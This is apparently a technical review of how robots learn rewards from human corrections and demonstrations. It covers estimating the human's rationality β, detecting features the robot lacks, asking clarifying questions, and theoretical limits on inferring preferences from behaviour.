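*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) measures such habits. Each person watches a simulated car drive 16 prepared routes, some successful and some not, and turns a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. A planning algorithm has already calculated the best steering. A neural network learns to predict the difference between the person's steering and the best steering, using a short list of numbers that describes the person's style, such as whether they steer too much or too late.

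Each new person completes the same 16 routes. The system keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the numbers that describe that person's style. It can then correct their steering on a new task for which nobody has calculated the best answer.

In the user study, the car reached its goal more often when it learned from the corrected steering than when it had the same kind of training without corrections or copied people's driving (p < 0.001 for both). Participants also trusted it more and reported less workload. An earlier version, which Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) described in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, improved people's corrective steering by 63 percent.

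The method learns a driving policy rather than a reward, but a reward learner could correct a person's input in the same way before interpreting it. This would require assuming, as Schrum and colleagues do, that people make similar errors from one task to the next. The test drive was also similar to the calibration drives. A harder problem for reward learning is that the method treats every departure from the planner's route as an error. If someone steers wide because they prefer to stay well away from obstacles, the system will learn to remove a preference that the learned reward should include.

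Developers of language models face a related problem, because they train on comparisons from many annotators and seldom know which answers are right. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that alternates between inferring the most likely true preference for each comparison and re-estimating how often each annotator reports something else. It then gives inconsistent data less weight in training. The method needs no calibration reward, but an annotator who sincerely disagrees with most of the others can look unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead proposes checking whether each annotator's answers stay the same over time, with different wording and with the options in a different order. This would separate careless answers from consistent disagreement, though an annotator can also be consistently wrong.

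## What the robot should do when confidence is low

Bobu and colleagues describe four options for the robot when its estimate of β is far below the usual value. All four start from the joint belief b(θ, β) over weights and confidence.

If the person and the robot are doing a job together, such as moving an object, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. It does so when the most probable β is below a threshold ε under every hypothesis:

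argmax_β b(β | θ) < ε for every θ

If the robot works close to someone who only corrects it now and then, it can apply the same test but discard the input and carry on with its task. The arm still gives way to a push, but the robot learns nothing from it.

A robot that plans under uncertainty doesn't need a threshold. It can sum the belief over β and choose the trajectory with the highest expected reward:

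max_ξ Σ b(θ) · r_θ(ξ)

The sum runs over all θ. An input that no θ explains barely changes the belief b(θ), and so barely changes the plan. The scaled update for physical corrections approximates this rule.

The robot can also weight each hypothesis by its β, which Bobu and colleagues expect to favour the parts of the task about which it is most certain:

max_ξ Σ b(θ, β) · β · r_θ(ξ)

### The four rules on the cup task

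The earlier example with three routes shows how these rules differ. Route L avoids the laptop, S is the shortest, and H keeps the cup away from the person's body. The robot has no feature for distance from the body. Initially, it considers β = 0 and β = 3 equally likely, and it gives "the laptop matters" a probability of 0.40 and "only length matters" 0.60, so it plans to take S. The person then shows it H.

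| Rule | Result after one demonstration of H | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | β = 0 has probability 0.76 under one hypothesis and 0.88 under the other | None until the person answers |
| Discard the input | "The laptop matters" stays at 0.40 | S |
| Average over β | "The laptop matters" rises to 0.44 | S |
| Weight by β | The weighted reward is 0.31 for L and 0.20 for S | L |

Under the last rule, pairs with β = 0 drop out of the sum, so the robot makes the same choice as a learner that fixed β at 3. Halving every β would also leave the ranking of the routes unchanged. Weighting by β can therefore favour one hypothesis over another, but it can't make the robot cautious when all of them fit badly.

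None of the rules selects H, and the robot could reach it only by asking. If the person is right about something the robot can't represent and the robot discards their input, it will carry hot coffee past them again on the next run, and they will have to push it away again.

Whether the robot should ask a question depends partly on how often it will repeat the task. Suppose it will carry the cup 100 more times, and answering a question is as much trouble for the person as 10 bad runs. If the answer would fix the problem, asking is worthwhile when there is more than a one in ten chance that the input concerned a missing feature. If the robot will carry the cup only once more, asking is never worthwhile, because it could prevent at most one bad run.

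### Teaching the robot a missing feature

When confidence is low because the robot's hypothesis space can't explain the person's input, the robot can fix the problem only by changing that space. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a robot that responds to low confidence by asking the person to teach it a new feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*.

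The person teaches with feature traces, moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach distance from their body, they could start with the cup at their chest and draw it away until they feel comfortable. They don't have to give any position a number, which people do unreliably.

A neural network then learns a function φ that gives each state s a value for the new feature. The training uses the noisy-rational formula for a choice between two states:

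P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Training raises this probability for every pair in which s comes before s′ in a trace. A trace with 20 states contains 190 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of data. Training also pulls the starting points of different traces towards the same value, and does the same for their end points. The robot then adds φ to its list of features and returns to learning weights from corrections.

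In tests on a real seven-jointed arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The user study took place online with a simulated arm because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its 12 participants found the procedure intuitive, and although their traces were noisier, the resulting features were still informative.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also compared the method with a deep network that learned the reward directly from the raw state. When the robot already had some of the features, learning the missing one separately gave a reward that generalised better to new situations. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the method still usually did better, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices.

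Mehta and Losey compared the feature-learning method with their own learner, which has no feature list. A simulated person gave the feature-learning robot ten extra traces for each missing feature, but it still did worse than their learner whenever a feature was missing.

Traces suit some features better than others. People can easily give traces that move away from an object in all directions, but they find it harder to give varied traces for slowing down near objects. For features that concern objects, people could also make traces by rearranging the scene, as Ngui and colleagues propose.

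The method also has the weaknesses of the confidence estimate it relies on. A clumsy push can make the robot request a feature it already has, and if a known feature happens to explain the input, the robot never requests a new one.

### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot can have every feature it needs and still learn the wrong weights, because people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may not notice how close it passes to the laptop. Merker and colleagues designed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for this problem. They give each feature its own β:

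P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. The robot can't infer βᵢ from demonstrations alone, because the formula contains only the product βᵢθᵢ. For the laptop feature, a product near zero could mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop, or that they care but weren't paying attention to it. ASQ looks for features that the person may have neglected, then asks about them.

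High variance in a feature across demonstrations is a sign that the person neglected it. Suppose three demonstrations pass 29, 30 and 31 cm from the laptop, and 20, 45 and 70 cm from the person's body. The variances are 1 and 625 cm², so the person probably attended to the laptop and not to their body.

What counts as high variance differs between features. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate people for each possible subset of features they might care about, and record how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't. If a variance of 625 is four times as likely when a feature is neglected as when it is attended to, and the prior odds are even, the probability of neglect is 0.8. The robot makes this comparison for every subset of features and picks the most probable subset. Irrelevant features also vary a lot, so a language model first removes those that a typical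 person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

The robot then names the feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The learner looks for a single θ that explains the old and new demonstrations together, but it trusts them about different things:

| | β for the named feature | β for every other feature |
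|---|---|---|
| Old demonstrations | Low | High |
| New demonstrations | High | Low |

Without this weighting, ten old demonstrations that ignored the laptop could outweigh three new ones that avoid it. Merker and colleagues tuned the low and high values on simulated feedback.

In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup, and four features mattered: distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five that targeted whichever features the robot asked about. With one neglected feature, ASQ recovered the reward better than asking about random features in all four cases, and came close to a version that was always given the right feature to ask about. ASQ also did better than random questions with two neglected features, but how much better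 depended on which two.

### What happened when people answered

Twelve people then guided a real arm by hand. The robot started from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. The experimenters told participants all four objectives, so everyone knew the neglected feature mattered. Each participant added three demonstrations under each of three conditions. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the trajectories the robot ranked highest, as a share of the full range of rewards.

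| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Carried out the motion it had learned (a rollout) | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The differences between conditions were significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), but the improvement was only about 2 percent of the range.

The effect of the explanation depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the demonstrations equally, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as without guidance. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). They argue that only the explanation justifies those weights, because otherwise the robot can't know what the person was concentrating on. That is reasonable, but the study supports using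 the explanation and the weights together. It gives little evidence that the explanation by itself led to more informative demonstrations.

With the explanation, people reported concentrating on the named feature, and the other features varied more. But they interpreted the request in two ways. Some kept the arm as far as possible from the laptop, while others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than it had been without guidance. Naming a feature doesn't make clear what kind of demonstration would help.

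The robot in this study always named the correct feature, so the study tested the robot's question but not whether variance reveals what real people have neglected. With ASQ, the robot also requests demonstrations without first asking whether the feature matters to the person. Merker and colleagues suggest adding that step, which could save someone who doesn't care about the feature some work.

### Asking for comparisons instead of demonstrations

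Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to give good ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps the diagnosis from ASQ but has the robot ask which of two motions the person prefers.

The robot first corrects its belief about the weights by keeping what it learned about the features the person attended to, discarding what it learned about the neglected ones, and moving the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when the robot chooses questions by information gain, it selects pairs of motions that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on, and then set β to zero for all the other features when it interprets the answer.

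In simulation, the corrected belief improved the recovered reward by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard preference learning. When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good weight and performed worse until answers to its questions replaced the lost information.

When only one feature was neglected, telling the simulated person to focus on it also became harmful after a few questions. Performance declined from its peak because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

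In a study with 12 people, both the corrected belief and the explanations improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each). The explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002). The researchers again gave the robot the correct diagnosis. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes a related kind of question, in which people choose the better option and say which of its features they like.

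### Showing the person what the robot has understood

People can teach better if they can see what the robot has already learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had a learner predict the teacher's next action while the teacher was sorting objects into bins. The learner uses its whole belief to find the most probable action:

â = argmax_a Σ P(a | θ) · b(θ)

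It then indicates the predicted bin, moving more slowly when it is less certain.

In an online study, 87 people taught virtual learners with and without this feedback. When the learner started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, feedback led people to choose more useful examples, and it learned the task better. When the learner had no feature for an object's shape, it couldn't learn the rule. With feedback, people were then less likely to overestimate what it had learned, but they gave more examples before realising that they couldn't teach it, and its final performance was slightly worse. People can therefore see from a prediction that something is wrong without realising that a feature is missing.

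Huang and colleagues also tested a real robot that looked towards the predicted bin. Only nine of the 17 participants realised what the gaze meant, and feedback improved the robot's learning only for them. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed that were supposed to show confidence. All participants taught the robot without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. When confidence is low, it is probably safer for the robot to say plainly that it can't explain an input than to use a subtle cue.

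Rollouts had a similar problem in the ASQ study, where people who watched the robot's planned motion often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. Yet five of the 12 participants preferred rollouts, as many as preferred explanations, and some found a concrete motion easier to correct. A robot could combine explanations and rollouts by naming the feature and showing the motion it is unsure about.

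### The burden of frequent questions

Huang and colleagues point to earlier research in which people became frustrated and disengaged when a robot's questions took control of the teaching away from them. The type of question matters too. In a study by Merker and colleagues, one group answered comparisons after an explanation, and a separate group gave demonstrations after one. Answering comparisons was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a workload questionnaire, p = 0.002), but overall workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.205). In the ASQ study itself, where everyone gave the same number of demonstrations, naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload either.

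A designer could limit questions by having the robot ask only when the expected information is worth the person's time, as some methods for choosing comparisons do. But those methods calculate information about θ within the current hypothesis space, so they assign no value to discovering a missing feature. A confidence threshold can prompt the robot to ask about missing features, but it can also cause false alarms.

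Suppose a person makes 100 corrections, and ten of them concern a missing feature. A test that flags 80 percent of those ten and 20 percent of the others will produce 26 alarms, 18 of them false. If the robot asks for ten feature traces after each alarm, the person will give 180 unnecessary traces.

The robot could instead wait until two similar corrections both have low confidence. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from 20 to 4 percent and the detection rate from 80 to 64 percent. But someone who finds the arm hard to push will probably be clumsy both times, so waiting would help least with the people who trigger the most false alarms.

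## Checking whether the confidence estimate can be trusted

To work out how many false alarms a threshold will cause, a designer has to know how often each possible cause produces a low β. A low β can come from a careless person, a clumsy interface, a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose. A high β can also mislead, as when people who kept the cup away from their body happened to keep it away from the laptop too. There are proofs about how far anyone can separate these causes, and a designer can test how well a particular robot does so.

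### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, turns the reward into behaviour, p(R). An observer sees only this behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

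Suppose someone always guides the cup around the laptop. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| What the person wants | How they plan |
|---|---|
| A dry laptop | They pick the best route |
| Coffee on the laptop | They pick the worst route |
| Nothing in particular | They go around laptops out of habit |

Watching the person in more rooms doesn't help, because the three explanations make the same prediction in every room. Without further assumptions, any policy the robot follows will have at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

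Preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that program. By this measure, explanations like the last one in the table are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person's wants and biases would be longer than these odd explanations. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

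The noisy-rational formula has the same ambiguity. β and the reward appear in it only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A learner rules out the reversed pair only because its designer doesn't allow β to be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because observation alone can't justify it. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share such assumptions.

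### Which errors in the human model matter

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how wrong the designer's assumed choice formula can be for a learner that has unlimited data and can consider every reward function on the robot's states and actions.

A learner that assumes people always act optimally can fail if that assumption is even slightly wrong. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can still rank options correctly when its β is wrong. Suppose a person takes the detour 73 percent of the time. The learner infers that the detour is better by 1 if it assumes β = 1, and by 0.5 if it assumes β = 2, but it ranks the routes correctly either way. If the learner only has to find the best behaviour, the model works for almost any pattern of human error, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often.

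This seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β increases regret. But their learner had only a few inputs, so a single mistake could mislead it. A learner with weights of fixed length also can't shrink the reward to compensate for a β that is too high, which is another reason for it to estimate β.

None of the standard models is robust to wrong assumptions about how much people discount the future or how they think the world works. Suppose that, before discounting, a nearby spot for the cup is worth 1 to the person and a spot three steps farther on is worth 1.2. Someone who discounts by 10 percent per step values the farther spot at 1.2 × 0.9³ = 0.87, so they usually pick the nearer one. A robot that assumes a discount of 1 percent infers that the farther spot is worth less than 1.03 before discounting. It therefore chooses the nearer spot too, even though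 the farther one is worth 1.16 at the robot's own discount rate.

Skalse and Abate count a learned reward as wrong if the best behaviour under it differs at all from the best behaviour under the true reward. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct behaviour, but they don't prove it. Their theorems also assume that the true reward is one the learner can consider, so they don't cover cases where the true reward depends on features the learner lacks.

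Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the human model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. In a version of their example, a person can put a cup anywhere along a shelf. The robot's model of the person is correct except at one spot at the far right, a trillionth of the shelf wide, which people who prefer the left end choose a billion times as often as the model predicts. This error affects fewer than one choice in a thousand. But when the robot sees a cup there, it infers odds of 2.7 to 1 that the person prefers the right end, while the true odds are about 370 million to 1 that they prefer the left.

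Such a person is very unlikely, and Hong and colleagues go on to give conditions that rule them out. The most important is that the log-likelihood of each choice, as a function of the weights, curves downward everywhere. Roughly, if raising a weight has begun to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Both the real person and the robot's model must meet this condition, and the data must be enough to identify the true weights. Then

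average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c is the minimum curvature. For a choice between two options that differ by 1 in a single feature, the curvature of the noisy-rational model is at most β²/4. This makes the factor 2/c at least 8 when β = 1 and at least 89 when β = 0.3, so the guarantee is weakest when confidence is low.

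The condition can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Still, in their simulated grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small model errors never caused large reward errors.

They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the robot's model of the pilot moved from near-perfect flying towards this policy, the robot estimated the pad's location more accurately. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and the simulated person was a policy trained on ten people's pooled data.

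These results are most reassuring when the model is already close to the truth, which the usual default may not be. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming a Boltzmann person with β = 10 did far more harm than the person's biases did when the robot knew about them. In one example, a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a poor reward because the better one is out of sight. The robot concludes that the poor reward can't be much worse than the good one.

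### How far extra information narrows the gap

A designer can assume that β isn't negative, which rules out explanations in which the person tends to choose options with lower reward. The designer can then use inputs for a known reward to estimate how reliable the person is when pursuing it. The person may not be equally reliable with other rewards, since a planner can treat each one differently. In tests by Ghosal and colleagues, a fitted β carried over to new rewards better for some simulated biases than for others.

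Comparing several types of input can narrow down the cause further. The table shows how each cause should affect β, based on the definitions rather than an experiment. The last column assumes that the person expresses the same preference in an easier way, such as by comparing two motions.

| Cause | β for a known target | β for the person's own preference, with an easier input |
|---|---|---|
| Careless person | Low | Low |
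| Clumsy interface | Low | Higher |
| Wrong choice set for the first input type | Low | Higher |
| Missing feature | Normal | Low |
| Correlated feature | Normal | High until the layout changes |

A clumsy interface and a wrong choice set look the same here. The designer can try to separate them by recomputing β from the same inputs with a choice set limited to what the interface allows.

All these inputs are still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to them together as well as separately. Designers are more likely to face a mistake that affects every type of input in the same way than a person who always demonstrates, compares and speaks against their own wishes. Someone who underestimates how far coffee splashes may demonstrate a path 5 cm from the laptop, prefer that path in comparisons, and describe it as safe. The robot would learn with high confidence that 5 cm is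 enough.

### The robot's own behaviour changes the input

A β measured with one robot may not apply to another, or to the same robot after it has improved. Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found that people corrected a competent robot earlier than a poor one. When the robot moved directly or made its goal obvious, people stepped in with about 15 percent of the path left for the competent robot and less than 5 percent for the poor one. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

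The robot's competence also affects what it can learn when nobody corrects it. The poor robot would have failed in 48 of its 64 attempts, and people missed 11.3 percent of those failures. Given their rate of unnecessary corrections, about 26 percent of the attempts they left alone were failures. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 1 percent. Wang and colleagues report 4.1 percent for the poor robot and 7.1 percent for the good one, and advise learners to trust silence less when the robot is competent. Those figures don't fit the error rates they report, which support trusting silence more when the robot is competent.

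How the robot moves may affect estimates based on effort. When the poorly performing robot exaggerated its motion to make its goal obvious, the link between a correction's effort and its precision was weaker than when the robot moved directly (p = 0.0075). However, this analysis treated more than 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, so the p-value may be too small.

People also adapt to what they think the robot has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it look as if it were learning. People still changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. The review is preliminary and took its studies from the reference list of one earlier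 publication.

When a person exaggerates their input, a reward learner may overestimate how much they care about a feature. Exaggeration could also create a feedback loop. If a robot discards a push because β̂ is low, it will seem not to have noticed the push, so the person may push harder. With the estimator that Bobu and colleagues use for physical corrections, a harder push in the same direction gives an even lower β̂, which makes the robot more likely to discard it. Nobody seems to have tested for this loop. Designers should calibrate β with the robot behaving as it will in use, and recalibrate when its behaviour changes noticeably.

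### A test procedure

The table lists six tests, ordered roughly by how much new work each requires once the designer has some inputs with a known purpose.

| Test | What failure looks like | Similar published work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a known feature from the learner | β hardly falls | Bobu and colleagues scored the same pushes with different sets of features |
| Vary β and watch the learned behaviour | The robot's choice changes within the plausible range of β | Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated learners the wrong β |
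| Predict held-out inputs | People choose the favoured option less often than β implies | Wang and Fitzgerald predicted people's goals and the timing of their corrections |
| Ask for inputs toward a known target | β is low, or varies widely between targets | Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four rewards and tested it on a fifth |
| Test on new people | The estimate works only for the people whose data set the thresholds | Bobu and colleagues used separate groups to calibrate and to test the robot |
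| Plant a correlated feature, then separate the two | β stays high after the features come apart | Bobu and colleagues had people avoid their own body on a route where this could also mean avoiding the laptop |

**Removing a feature.** The designer deletes one feature at a time from the learner and recomputes the confidence estimate, β, for inputs about that feature. Since the robot has to judge single inputs, a useful measure is how often a randomly chosen input that the learner's features can explain has a higher β than a randomly chosen input that they can't. A useless estimate would score 50 percent. If β stays high after a feature is deleted, another feature probably explains the same inputs, and the designer can use the two features as a pair in the last test.

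**Varying β.** In the earlier three-route example, suppose again that "the laptop matters" has a prior probability of 0.40 and the person shows the robot H once. The table shows whether the robot then avoids the laptop (L) or takes the shortest route (S) when it treats β as fixed.

| Assumed β | Probability that the laptop matters | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | S |
| 1 | 0.46 | S |
| 2 | 0.53 | L |
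| 3 | 0.61 | L |

The robot's choice of route changes at a β of about 1.6. If calibration shows only that β lies between 1 and 3, the robot can't tell from the demonstration which route to take and needs more input. If it would choose the same route throughout that range, a better estimate of β would not change its behaviour.

**Predicting held-out inputs.** At β = 3, a person should pick the better of two motions about 95 percent of the time if its reward is higher by 1. If they pick it in only seven of ten new comparisons, something is probably wrong, because at β = 3 a person would make that many mistakes in only about one of every hundred sets of ten. The designer should hold out whole layouts as well as single inputs, since a learner can predict another path through the same room for the wrong reasons.

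A failed prediction is stronger evidence than a successful one, because several explanations can lead to the same correct prediction. For example, all three explanations of the person who avoids the laptop predict the next detour perfectly. The extremely short-sighted people that Ghosal and colleagues simulated are a less contrived case of the same problem. Wang and Fitzgerald used predictions as a test because nobody can observe a person's true values directly, and the same limit applies to any learner outside the laboratory.

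In a test with a known target, a missing feature can't explain a low β, so the designer can concentrate on the controls, the instructions and the choice set. The designer needs several targets to tell whether one value of β is enough. Some should be awkward to reach with the interface, or the test will overestimate how reliable people will be in use.

**Testing on new people.** The designer should split the data by person. If pushes from the same person appear in both the calibration and the test data, the test partly measures how well the robot has learned that person's habits. Reporting false alarms for each person also helps, because an acceptable average can hide one user whose corrections the robot nearly always discards. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095), so results from beginners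 alone may not apply to regular users.

**Planting a correlated feature.** The designer asks people to keep the cup away from their body, which the robot can't represent, and places the laptop so that the same route avoids both the body and the laptop. β should be high at this stage. The designer then moves the laptop and repeats the request. In the three-route example, people first show L and then H. The learner starts with even odds, as it did when the example first appeared.

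| Demonstrations so far | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|
| Three of L | 0.11 |
| Three of L, one of H | 0.28 |
| Three of L, two of H | 0.55 |
| One of H, starting afresh | 0.82 |

A learner that pools all the demonstrations detects the problem slowly, because the three that fitted by coincidence still support a high β. A learner that starts afresh in the new layout detects it after a single demonstration. The designer should therefore compute β separately for each layout as well as for all the data together, and treat a sharp drop in one layout as a sign that a feature may be missing, even if the pooled value remains high.
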